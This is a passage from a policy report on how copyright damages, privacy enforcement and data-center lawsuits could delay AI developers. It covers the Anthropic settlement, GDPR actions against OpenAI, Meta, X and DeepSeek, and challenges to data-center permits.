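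Copyright owners can claim statutory damages only if they registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Most people who write on the web never register anything, so most of the text in a training set isn't eligible. The rule also excludes many books. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated files, but only 482,460 works remained after lawyers removed duplicates and books that didn't meet the registration and related requirements.

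If every one of the 10.8 million works in the news publishers' suit against OpenAI and Microsoft qualified, the range would be enormous:

| Award per work | Anthropic's 482,460 books | 10.8 million news works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million | $8.1 billion |
| $3,109 (what Anthropic agreed to pay) | $1.5 billion | $33.6 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion | $324 billion |
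| $150,000 (maximum if willful) | $72.4 billion | $1.62 trillion |

The number of awards in the news case could be much smaller, because all the parts of a compilation count as one work under the statute. In 2010 the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind the judge in the Times case, allowed one award per music album instead of one per song. OpenAI can argue that a day's newspaper is a compilation too. If every 100 articles counted as one work, the minimum would fall from $8.1 billion to $81 million. The publishers can answer that they post each article separately online.

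Awards near the top of the range are unlikely. The statute requires only that an award be "just", and Samuelson thinks very large sums would be hard to justify when most training data came from the open internet and the owners' actual losses may be tiny. Willfulness is also hard to prove against a developer whose reading of fair use some judges share, although downloading from a known pirate site is easier to call willful. Several courts have also warned that huge totals made up of many small statutory awards may violate the constitutional right to due process.

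Developers still settle to avoid even a small chance of an enormous verdict. Judge Alsup let the authors sue Anthropic as a class in July 2025, with a trial set for December. Anthropic warned the trial and appeals courts that the potential damages created a "death knell" situation that would force it to settle, according to Mondaq's *Why Anthropic's Copyright Settlement Changes the Rules for AI Training*. It agreed to settle in August. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* puts Anthropic's potential damages at more than $1 trillion, or roughly seven million downloads at $150,000 each.

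A jury could have awarded up to $72.4 billion for the books on the final list, more than five times the $13 billion that Anthropic raised from investors that September. Even a 3% chance of such a verdict has an expected cost of $2.2 billion, which is more than the settlement. An appeal would not have removed the pressure, since a defendant usually has to post a bond to delay payment during an appeal.

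### What Anthropic paid and what it kept

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the settlement at about $3,000 a work before costs and fees, four times the $750 that courts most often award. By April, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. Some authors wanted more, but the judge thought they had not realistically weighed the risk of a trial.

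Anthropic is paying its settlement in installments. Courthouse News reports that $300 million was due soon after preliminary approval in September 2025, another $300 million five days after final approval, and $450 million on each of the first two anniversaries of preliminary approval. The company therefore had two years to raise or earn most of the money.

Anthropic also had to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and every copy made from them. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) notes an exception for files that the company must preserve for legal reasons. The settlement did not affect Anthropic's models. When one author asked for them to be deleted, the judge replied that this went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. Anthropic said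 it had not used either pirate library to train any model it released commercially.

The settlement gives Anthropic limited protection. It covers only the acquisition and copying of the listed books before August 25, 2025, so the same authors can still sue over what Claude writes or over anything Anthropic did later. Owners of 1,802 works opted out in time, and some have filed their own suits, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

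### Later settlements and licenses

Two makers of AI music generators settled with record companies soon afterwards, for undisclosed sums. Universal Music settled with Udio in October 2025, and Udio stopped letting users download the songs they made. Warner Music settled with Suno a month later, and Suno said it would launch licensed models in 2026 and then retire its existing ones. Both start-ups had to change their products in ways that Anthropic did not, probably because they needed the record companies' catalogs and had much less money to offer.

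Licensing has been cheaper than the largest settlement. The prices below come from press reports, since the companies seldom publish them:

| Buyer and seller | Date | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Reddit | Early 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| OpenAI and News Corp | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products |
| Microsoft and HarperCollins | November 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years, split between author and publisher |
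| Amazon and The New York Times | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |

At HarperCollins's price, a three-year license for all 482,460 books in the Anthropic case would have cost $2.4 billion, more than Anthropic paid to settle. Buying and scanning a used copy of each book would have cost far less than either. A developer that has to license its data can therefore pay for the best-known sources, but the price depends greatly on whether courts let it train on ordinary copies it buys.

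### What the largest developers can afford

Anthropic had revenue of $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At that rate, it takes in the $1.5 billion settlement amount in about eight days. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's growth slowed that quarter and it returned to an operating loss. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the $567 million loss to $5 billion of spending on short-term computing power, which is more than three times the settlement.

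The company's net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but nearly all of it came from outside its operations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes an $80 billion loss in the first half of the year as mostly an accounting effect of the company's rising value, which made the notes it had issued worth more. He puts its available funds at $131 billion. The settlement equals less than 0.2% of the company's $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments.

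OpenAI said in March 2026 that it had raised $122 billion and was earning about $2 billion a month. The minimum award on 10.8 million works would have equaled about four months of that revenue. An award at Anthropic's rate would have taken more than a quarter of the money it raised, and OpenAI would have had to raise more or buy fewer chips. The large cloud companies could absorb these awards more easily. In February 2026 Amazon planned to invest about $200 billion that year, or about $1.5 billion every three days. Alphabet planned to invest $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion.

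Another way to judge these sums is by the computing power they would buy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including its chips. At the lower figure, $1.5 billion would buy 30 megawatts, or 3% of such a site, and $33.6 billion would buy about two-thirds. Paying an award of the larger amount would be enough to delay a developer that couldn't replace the money.

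Investors are likely to replace the money a developer loses to damages and settlements unless they think the liability has no limit. In the filing for its share offering in October 2026, Anthropic warns investors that courts in the United States and elsewhere have not authoritatively resolved how copyright law applies to training. Anthropic also states its good-faith belief that its practices are fair use, according to *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). Tamlin Bason of Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic*, calls unresolved copyright litigation a central risk to such offerings because it is "so hard to quantify".

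Despite that risk, Anthropic proposed to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17. The sale would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees, around 40 times what the company owed the authors.

### The same bill for a small developer

Statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed, and small developers often train on the same collections as large ones. Books3 is a widely used set of 196,640 pirated books. If all of them qualified, the minimum award would be $147 million. Nvidia, which authors have sued over Books3, could easily pay that, but it would bankrupt a start-up that had raised $50 million. The Foundation for American Innovation calculated that a claim over 12 million images could cost Stability AI $1.8 trillion at the maximum rate for willful infringement. No court is likely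 to award that, but even the ordinary minimum would be $9 billion, far more than the company could pay.

Legal costs can put a small company out of business before a court awards any damages, as happened to Ross Intelligence. The authors' lawyers in the Anthropic case valued their time at $27 million, including work they still expected to do, even though the case never reached trial. A defendant also has to pay lawyers to review the same evidence. Frontier developers can spread that expense over billions of dollars of revenue, so copyright litigation may leave them with fewer rivals.

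### The burden of discovery

Discovery also takes engineers' time and can force a developer to change how it handles its users' data. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. The news publishers thought deleted chats might show users getting around the newspapers' paywalls. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but it now had to keep them for users of its free and ordinary paid plans and for many businesses that built products on its models. The order exempted its enterprise and education plans.

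OpenAI objected that the order to save chats made it break its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025, after four and a half months, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. OpenAI released GPT-5, its next frontier model, in August while the order was in force, so the order did not visibly delay the release.

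The publishers then asked for a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only relevant chats, but Wang ordered it to produce all of them, and Stein agreed in January 2026. In October OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the sample, or about one in 830,000 chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The count comes from the defendant's own expert and covers only verbatim copying, but it suggests that the chats OpenAI resisted handing over may help its defense.

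### Training without copyrighted text

A developer that can pay damages might still lose the right to use the data. Researchers have tested the effect of such a loss by training models only on text that anyone may use.

The best-known test is *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), by Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues. They collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including government documents, research papers, old books and computer code. They then trained two seven-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, the first on one trillion tokens and the second on two trillion.

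The smaller training run gave roughly the same average score as Meta's first Llama model of the same size, which was trained on a similar amount of mostly unlicensed text. The two models differed much more on individual tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, Comma scored about 42% and Llama 35%. Comma also wrote better code. But on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, Comma scored 63% and Llama 76%. Casual writing about ordinary life is much harder to find under open licenses than scientific papers and code.

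Llama dates from early 2023, and models have improved greatly since. Qwen3 8B, a similar-sized model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, scored about 77% on MMLU after training on 36 trillion tokens. Better methods explain part of the gap between it and Comma, but much of the gap probably comes from training on 18 to 36 times as much data. Common Corpus, a larger open collection from the French company Pleias, has about two trillion tokens. Developers can reuse text, and Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same data work almost as well as new data. Even with four passes, Common Corpus would be equivalent to about eight trillion tokens, far fewer than Qwen3 8B used.

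Developers would lose less if the law only required them to leave out work whose owners object, as European Union law does. Fan and colleagues tested this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) by removing websites that block AI crawlers from the training data of models with 1.5 billion parameters. The models' general knowledge hardly changed, but they did worse in specialized fields such as biomedicine when the data lacked major publishers. Swiss researchers then trained Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens chosen under a similar rule. It scored about as well on general language tests as Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size, which had come out a year earlier.

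Some copyrighted material is more valuable for training than the rest. In Norway, de la Rosa and colleagues (2024) trained otherwise similar models with and without particular kinds of protected work. Newspapers and nonfiction books improved the models, while fiction seemed to make them slightly worse at the tasks tested. If that holds for larger models, a ban won by novelists on training with their books would not greatly weaken performance on such tasks, and news publishers would have a stronger bargaining position than novelists.

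### Synthetic data

Developers can also have one model write training data for another. Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024, got about 40% of its initial training from such synthetic data. GPT-4o wrote much of that data, but Phi-4 did better than GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. On a test of obscure facts, Phi-4 answered about 3% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-4o. A small model has less room to store facts, and synthetic exercises are also better for teaching methods than for teaching facts they don't include.

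Synthetic text works best alongside human writing. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large amounts of data, training on one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web text was five to ten times faster than training on ordinary web text alone at reaching the same accuracy in predicting text. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary text. Mixing in rephrased text would help a developer get more from a smaller licensed collection, but the developer would still need the collection.

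Phi-4's teacher model was trained on copyrighted works, as were most of the models that generate synthetic data today. A court that banned training on those works would also have to decide whether the ban covered the synthetic text.

### How far the small experiments carry over

No one has published a comparison of frontier-sized models trained with and without copyrighted text, so the value of that text at frontier scale is unknown. The small experiments could understate the loss from excluding it, because frontier developers need far more text than any open collection holds, and multiple-choice tests may miss gaps in a model's knowledge of recent events, popular culture or smaller languages.

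They could also overstate it. Much recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. This training needs few novels or newspapers. The abilities that would let AI speed up its own development are therefore among the least likely to be held back by a copyright ruling.

The loss of copyrighted text can be expressed as a delay, assuming extra computing power can make up for it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing four to five times a year. At four times a year, it doubles every six months. A developer that needed twice as much computing power to reach the same capability without copyrighted text would therefore get there about six months late. One that needed 20% more would be about seven weeks late. Licensing the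 most valuable sources would shorten either delay.

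## What privacy law has stopped, and for how long

European privacy regulators can stop a developer from using personal data much faster than a copyright owner can stop it from using a book, because they can usually issue the order themselves without asking a judge for an injunction. They enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law since 2018, and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue for disobeying.

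Under the European Union's one-stop shop, a company answers mainly to the privacy regulator of the member state where it has its European headquarters. Google, Meta, OpenAI and X all have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission has more influence over American developers than any other European regulator. Regulators in other member states can step in only in an emergency, within their own borders and for up to three months. The Irish regulator must go to court to get an urgent halt, but it does not have to wait for a trial. It first used this power in August 2024, against X (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

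### Whether developers may train on personal data

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable living person, including what that person has posted in public. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use it. A developer that has collected billions of web pages can't ask everyone mentioned in them, so developers rely on "legitimate interests", which lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a good enough reason and the people affected don't have a stronger reason to object.

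In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities agree on common positions, how this applies to AI. In EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, the authorities accepted that a developer can rely on legitimate interests if it meets three conditions:

1. It has a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. Building a chatbot to help users can qualify.
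2. It needs the personal data. If a model trained without personal data would serve the same purpose, the developer fails this test. It must also avoid using more than it needs.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data do not outweigh its own. Authorities consider how sensitive the data is, where it came from, and whether people could reasonably have expected someone to train a model on it.

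A developer can improve its chances on the third condition by skipping websites likely to contain sensitive material, replacing real names with fake ones, or letting people opt out before training starts. These safeguards cost little compared with a frontier training run, and most people never opt out, so the developer keeps most of the data. The second condition could be much stricter. A regulator that took it literally could ask why a model needs millions of strangers' posts to learn to write software. But the opinion leaves such judgments to each authority, case by case.

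In November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed to settle the matter in developers' favor by amending the GDPR to say that they may rely on legitimate interests to train AI. In November 2026, Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), which introduces a critical paper by the law professor Douwe Korff, still treated the amendment as a future change.

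### When an authority may order a model erased

An authority can fine a developer that trained a model unlawfully, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or make it erase the unlawful part of the data set. If erasing only that part is impossible, the EDPB says an authority may order the developer to erase the whole data set, the model, or both. Any such order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider how serious the violation was, how much personal data it involved, what erasure would cost, and whether retraining would solve the problem. The US Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders are usually worded much more broadly.

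A developer can also argue that its model contains no personal data. The GDPR does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model, so the developer could keep running it even if the training was unlawful. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data from its parameters or its answers.

Frontier models would have trouble passing that test, because they can reproduce some of their training text and answer questions about named people. Hamburg's data protection authority had been more lenient in July 2024, arguing that a language model stores only statistical relationships between fragments of words and so holds no personal data. The German and British courts split over almost the same question in the copyright cases. The EDPB took a middle position, telling authorities to examine each model. No European authority is known to have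 ordered a frontier developer to erase a model.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. Ten days earlier, a bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for its training, told people too little about it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the day after the order.

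ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28. By then OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). OpenAI did not have to withdraw or retrain a model. It had released GPT-4 two weeks before the order, and people outside Italy could still use it during the suspension.

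The Garante kept investigating, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and told it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI complained that the fine was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the period in question. By March 2026, OpenAI was taking in about €15 million every six hours.

In March 2025, the Court of Rome suspended the Italian data protection authority's decision to fine OpenAI, and on March 18, 2026, it annulled the decision. The court ruled on jurisdiction alone and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). OpenAI had opened an Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine. Under the EU's one-stop-shop rule, that made the Irish regulator responsible for any continuing violation. PPC Land (2026) expects the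 ruling to affect how authorities across Europe handle cross-border cases.

The fine was the only final GDPR decision any European authority had made about ChatGPT's launch, although authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations. Cross-Border Data Forum noted in March 2026 that the Garante might still appeal. So far the Garante's four-week order has achieved far more than its fine, which took 20 months to impose.

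### Meta's eleven-month delay

Meta planned to train its models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe, starting June 26, 2024. Users could object, but they had to fill in a form and give a reason, according to *Meta suspends using users' data to train artificial intelligence* by UODO, Poland's regulator. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. On June 14, after talks with the Irish regulator, Meta agreed to delay the training.

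Meta started the training on May 27, 2025, eleven months late. In the meantime it had made objecting easier, explained its plans more clearly, removed identifying details from the posts and added filters to the models' output. The Irish regulator did not forbid the revised plan. It told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked, according to the Cologne judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the German consumer association that tried to stop the training.

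The association had applied for an injunction on May 12, and the Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected the application on May 23, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative to using the posts. They also considered that the posts were already public and that users could object or make them private. The association also argued that Meta was breaking the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services. The court rejected that argument too, and nobody can appeal its decision, according to Loschelder (2025).

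Hamburg's authority had meanwhile begun its own emergency proceeding, which Taylor Wessing (2025) reported was meant to keep Meta from training on Germans' data for at least three more months. It dropped the proceeding after the Cologne ruling. The speed of European procedure also helped Meta, because a court cleared its training within two weeks, while American judges have spent years on the fair use question.

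### Grok and Brazil

On May 7, 2024, X began using its European users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI, but it did not offer all of them a way to opt out until weeks later. The Irish regulator asked X to stop using the posts and to postpone the next version of Grok. The regulator's lawyers told the High Court that X refused both requests (The Irish Times, *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved*, 2024). X called the orders the regulator wanted "draconian".

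On August 8, the day the case came before a judge, X promised to suspend its use of the posts it had collected between May 7 and August 1. It made the promise permanent on September 4 and said it had already deleted the data. The promise did not require X to delete any model trained on the posts. xAI released Grok-2 on August 13, so the regulator did not get its postponement. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok.

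On July 2, 2024, Brazil's data protection authority suspended the privacy policy under which Meta trained AI on Brazilians' posts and set a fine of R$50,000 (about $9,000) for each day Meta failed to comply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. A full year of fines would have cost Meta a little over $3 million. Meta complied anyway, and also withdrew its generative AI tools from Brazil, including one that made stickers for WhatsApp.

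The authority first upheld its order when Meta objected, then lifted it on August 30 after Meta agreed to a compliance plan, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*. Meta eventually got the data, as it did in Europe, but under the plan it would notify users by email and in its apps, describe the training more precisely and make it easier to refuse.

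### Newer cases

The longest interruption affected DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that would not negotiate. In January 2025 the Garante asked the company what it did with Italians' data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and on January 30 the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in force in March 2026. South Korea suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025 and allowed them again ten weeks later, after the company revised its privacy policy.

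The latest disputes concern AI agents, which can read a user's email and messages to act on the user's behalf. Those messages also contain information about other people, who never agreed to its use. In November 2026 the Irish regulator asked X to stop training on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about people other than the user. X confirmed it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

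On December 4 the Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several global technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents could reach, and that all of them had now promised not to. The Commission did not name the companies or say whether the promise protects people outside Europe.

| What stopped | Began | Ended | Length | What the company changed |
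|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | March 30, 2023 | April 28, 2023 | 29 days | Privacy notice, training opt-out, age check |
| Meta's training on Europeans' posts | June 14, 2024 | May 27, 2025 | 347 days (335 after the planned start) | Clearer notices, easier objections, removal of identifying details, output filters |
| Meta's training on Brazilians' posts | July 2, 2024 | August 30, 2024 | 59 days | Notices to users, easier refusal |
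| X's use of 12 weeks of European posts for Grok | August 8, 2024 | Never | Permanent | Deleted the posts |
| DeepSeek in Italy | January 30, 2025 | Still in force in March 2026 | More than 13 months | Nothing reported |
| New downloads of DeepSeek in South Korea | February 15, 2025 | April 28, 2025 | 72 days | Revised privacy policy |
| X's training on other people's data from Grok Bot | Confirmed November 17, 2026 | No end announced | Open | Suspended the practice |
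| Several companies' plans to train on private messages | Announced December 4, 2026 | No end announced | Open | Dropped the plans |

These are only the public cases. Ireland's Data Protection Commission also reviews products before launch, in talks that companies enter voluntarily, according to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* reports that Dale Sunderland, one of the commissioners, put the total at 180 AI products and services in four years. Some of those products probably reached Europe late or in a different form without the public hearing about it.

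One delay that did become public was to the launch of Bard, Google's first chatbot. Google opened it to about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the European Union, where the Irish regulator said it had not received the privacy assessment it needed. Google launched Bard in the EU in July.

### Requests for a freeze in American courts

The United States has no general federal privacy law and no regulator with powers like these. Americans who object to training on their data mostly have to sue, and two early suits asked for far more than any European authority has ordered.

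In June 2023, 16 people sued OpenAI and Microsoft in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI had taken the personal information of millions of people from the web without permission. The plaintiffs in *P.M. v. OpenAI* asked the court to freeze commercial access to ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products, as well as further commercial development, until the company adopted safeguards such as outside oversight. They withdrew the case that September, before any judge had considered the freeze.

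Other plaintiffs filed a similar complaint against the two companies that month. It went to Judge Chhabria, who later wrote the market dilution opinion in the Meta case. He dismissed it in May 2024 because it was so long and full of distractions that he could not tell whether it contained a valid claim. He added that federal courts were not the place to resolve its policy grievances.

The law firm behind *P.M.* sued Google in July 2023, in *J.L. v. Alphabet*. The plaintiffs wanted a council of outside experts that would have to approve uses of Google's AI products before release. Judge Martínez-Olguín dismissed the complaint in June 2024, also largely because it was long and unclear, but let the plaintiffs amend it. The amended version dropped the privacy claims and the council, leaving a copyright claim by the author Jill Leovy, the "J.L." of the title. That claim is now part of the class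 action against Google before Judge Lee.

No judge reached the merits in either case, so neither shows how an American court would rule on a well-drafted privacy claim. But both show how hard it is to get a general freeze through a private suit. The Garante could name a few specific failures and lift its order when OpenAI fixed them, whereas the American plaintiffs asked a judge to hold back an entire product line and then supervise it, based on violations they had not yet proved.

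A narrower American order may have affected one AI developer. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission put Twitter, now X, under a privacy order after the company used phone numbers collected for security to target ads. X has asked the commission to end the order, arguing that it blocks AI work, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026). The commission opened the request to public comment on June 3, 2026. But X has an interest in exaggerating the burden, and Grok still trains on American users' posts by default.

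### What the biometric suits did to Clearview AI

American privacy suits have done more damage where a statute gives people a clear right to sue. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get written consent before it collects a faceprint, a numerical description of a face. A company that breaks this rule owes $1,000 per violation if it was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless. As with copyright's statutory damages, plaintiffs don't need to prove a loss.

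By early 2020, Clearview AI had collected more than three billion photographs from Facebook and other websites and turned them into a face-search engine. Its customers were mostly police forces, but banks and shops had tried it too. The American Civil Liberties Union sued in Illinois that May. Under a settlement two years later, Clearview agreed never to sell access to its faceprint database to most private companies in the United States, and not to sell access in Illinois, even to police forces, for five years.

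A separate class action exposed Clearview to damages it could not pay. In March 2025 a federal judge approved an unusual settlement that gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the valuation the parties used. European authorities have fined Clearview about €90 million in total, but the company has no office in Europe and denies that European law applies to it.

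Clearview survived all of this. By 2023 its database held more than 30 billion images, ten times as many as when the suits began, and in September 2025 it signed a new contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The suits closed most of its private market and cost its owners almost a quarter of the company's value, but the search engine kept improving because the police could still pay for it.

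Facebook, a much richer company, gave up more. It agreed to pay $650 million to settle a suit under the same Illinois law, and in November 2021 it shut down its face recognition feature and said it would delete more than a billion faceprints. The feature earned little compared with the legal risk it created. A frontier developer's main model earns a lot compared with its legal risk, and no American statute gives people the kind of right over ordinary text about them that the Illinois law gives them over their faceprints.

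### Late launches and late models

None of these interruptions visibly delayed a frontier model. Meta is the company most likely to have been delayed, since it went longest without data it wanted. But during the pause it released Llama 3.1, its largest model at the time, in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. European posts might have made those models better, particularly at European languages and local references, which was Meta's argument for using them. But OpenAI and Anthropic were building models at least as capable without Facebook's posts, so developers didn't need the posts to reach the frontier.

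Europeans did wait for products. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 but in the European Union only in March 2025, and it blamed regulators for much of the delay. It also withheld from European users the versions of Llama that could interpret images. A late launch costs a developer some revenue, but Italy or even the whole EU is one market among many, and a developer can train its next model while the lawyers negotiate.

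Privacy law could matter more if developers come to depend on records of what agents do for their users. Someone's inbox shows how people handle real work over weeks, which few public web pages do. Where they apply, the December 2026 commitments keep developers from using that material. Developers can still pay people to carry out similar tasks, use the records of business customers who agree, or have models practice in simulated offices. If those substitutes turn out to be much worse, a privacy regulator would have withheld data that developers could not easily replace by spending more.

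An order to erase a frontier model would be a far larger step, but a developer running the model on American servers could withdraw from Europe and challenge the order from the United States. It would have to weigh losing its European customers against the cost of retraining. It might prefer to leave Europe for a few months if newer models will replace this one within a year.

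## Lawsuits against data centers and their power plants

Privacy regulators delayed the use of some training data and some product launches, but developers kept their chips running. A lawsuit against a data center threatens the computing power itself. Opponents usually sue over the site's approval, arguing that officials skipped part of the environmental review or did not give the public proper notice, or over pollution from equipment that runs without a permit, such as the gas turbines that generate a data center's electricity.

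A suit over an approval usually comes before construction, so if the plaintiffs win, the developer loses computing power it expected to have in a year or two. A pollution suit can come while the chips are running, and an order to switch off the turbines could interrupt a training run.

### Approvals that courts and tribunals have blocked

Ryan Companies, a Minnesota developer, expected to start building a $1 billion data center in the small city of Pine Island in July 2026, with Google as its first tenant. The project would occupy 100 acres of a 485-acre site, according to Engineering News-Record's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota*. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, a nonprofit, had challenged the city's environmental review. On May 22, Judge Patrick Biren issued a temporary restraining order that bars Ryan from beginning or continuing construction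 (Obando, 2026, *Judge halts Google data center project in Minnesota*).

Minnesota lets a city review a whole area based on the kinds of development it might allow there. The city can then approve individual projects faster, but it may finish the review before anyone knows how much water and electricity a particular data center will use. The nonprofit has challenged several such reviews as too vague. In October 2025 it also asked Pine Island for all its documents about the data center. The nonprofit considered the city's response incomplete, and some of the links in the response did not work.

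Biren found that the nonprofit might succeed, but he did not decide that the review was unlawful. He also weighed the nonprofit's argument that the case would become pointless if construction began first. Opponents of a building can get an early order more easily than copyright owners can, partly because a court can make an AI developer pay later for unlawful copying but cannot easily restore land after construction.

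Ryan estimated that the delay could cost it $5 million or more, about 0.5% of the project's price. Few companies would abandon a data center over that, so the order matters mainly because of the lost time. In early June Ryan was still reviewing the order and deciding what to do next.

On September 1, 2026, a tribunal inside the US Interior Department halted the Townsite data center near Boulder City, Nevada, before construction began. It was the first data center approved on federal public land. The department had approved it without reviewing the data center itself, relying on a years-old approval process for a solar project at the same location, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeal Halts Public Lands Data Center in Nevada Before Construction Begins* (2026). The group brought the appeal with the Sierra Club and local residents.

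The tribunal, the Interior Board of Land Appeals, thought the opponents were likely to win and granted a stay while it considers their case. A data center may need cooling water, backup generators and a lot of electricity, while a solar farm needs little of these, so the older study probably left out much of what the neighbors object to. The ruling does not guarantee rigorous reviews of other data centers proposed on public land in Nevada, though the Center for Biological Diversity expects it to. In granting a stay, the board only predicted how the case will end, and the Secretary of the Interior can take the case over.

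In December 2023, Prince William County in Virginia rezoned about 2,100 acres next to the Manassas battlefield for a much larger project, the Prince William Digital Gateway, where the developers QTS and Compass planned up to 37 data centers. In August 2025, Judge Kimberly Irving declared the rezoning void because the county had not given residents the legally required notice before the vote. The developers appealed.

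The defect at Prince William was in the public notice and did not concern noise, water or power lines. A county can fix such a defect by publishing a proper notice, holding another hearing and voting again, which might take a few months. But the mistake can end a project if its political support has weakened before the second vote. The Prince William board had approved the rezoning by four votes to three, in its last weeks before newly elected members took office, and the incoming chair, Deshundra Jefferson, had campaigned against it.

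Some lawsuits are about whether a project needs environmental review at all. California's environmental review law applies when officials use their judgment to approve a project, but not when they only check it against fixed rules, as they do for many ordinary building permits. Imperial County put a data center of about 950,000 square feet in the fixed-rules category, and the City of Imperial sued over that decision. If a county is right about the category, opponents have no review to challenge, but if it is wrong, it has to start a review from scratch, which takes much longer than correcting a flawed one.

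### What the Supreme Court changed

Federal environmental reviews have become harder to challenge since May 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal railway regulator approved the line after writing an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court threw out the approval because the regulator had not adequately studied the extra oil drilling and refining that the railway would lead to.

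All eight justices who took part sided with the regulator. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that an agency does not have to study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place from the one it is approving. He also wrote that judges should defer to an agency's choices about how much detail to include in its review. Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on the narrower ground that the regulator had no power to reject a railway because of what its customers might do with the oil.

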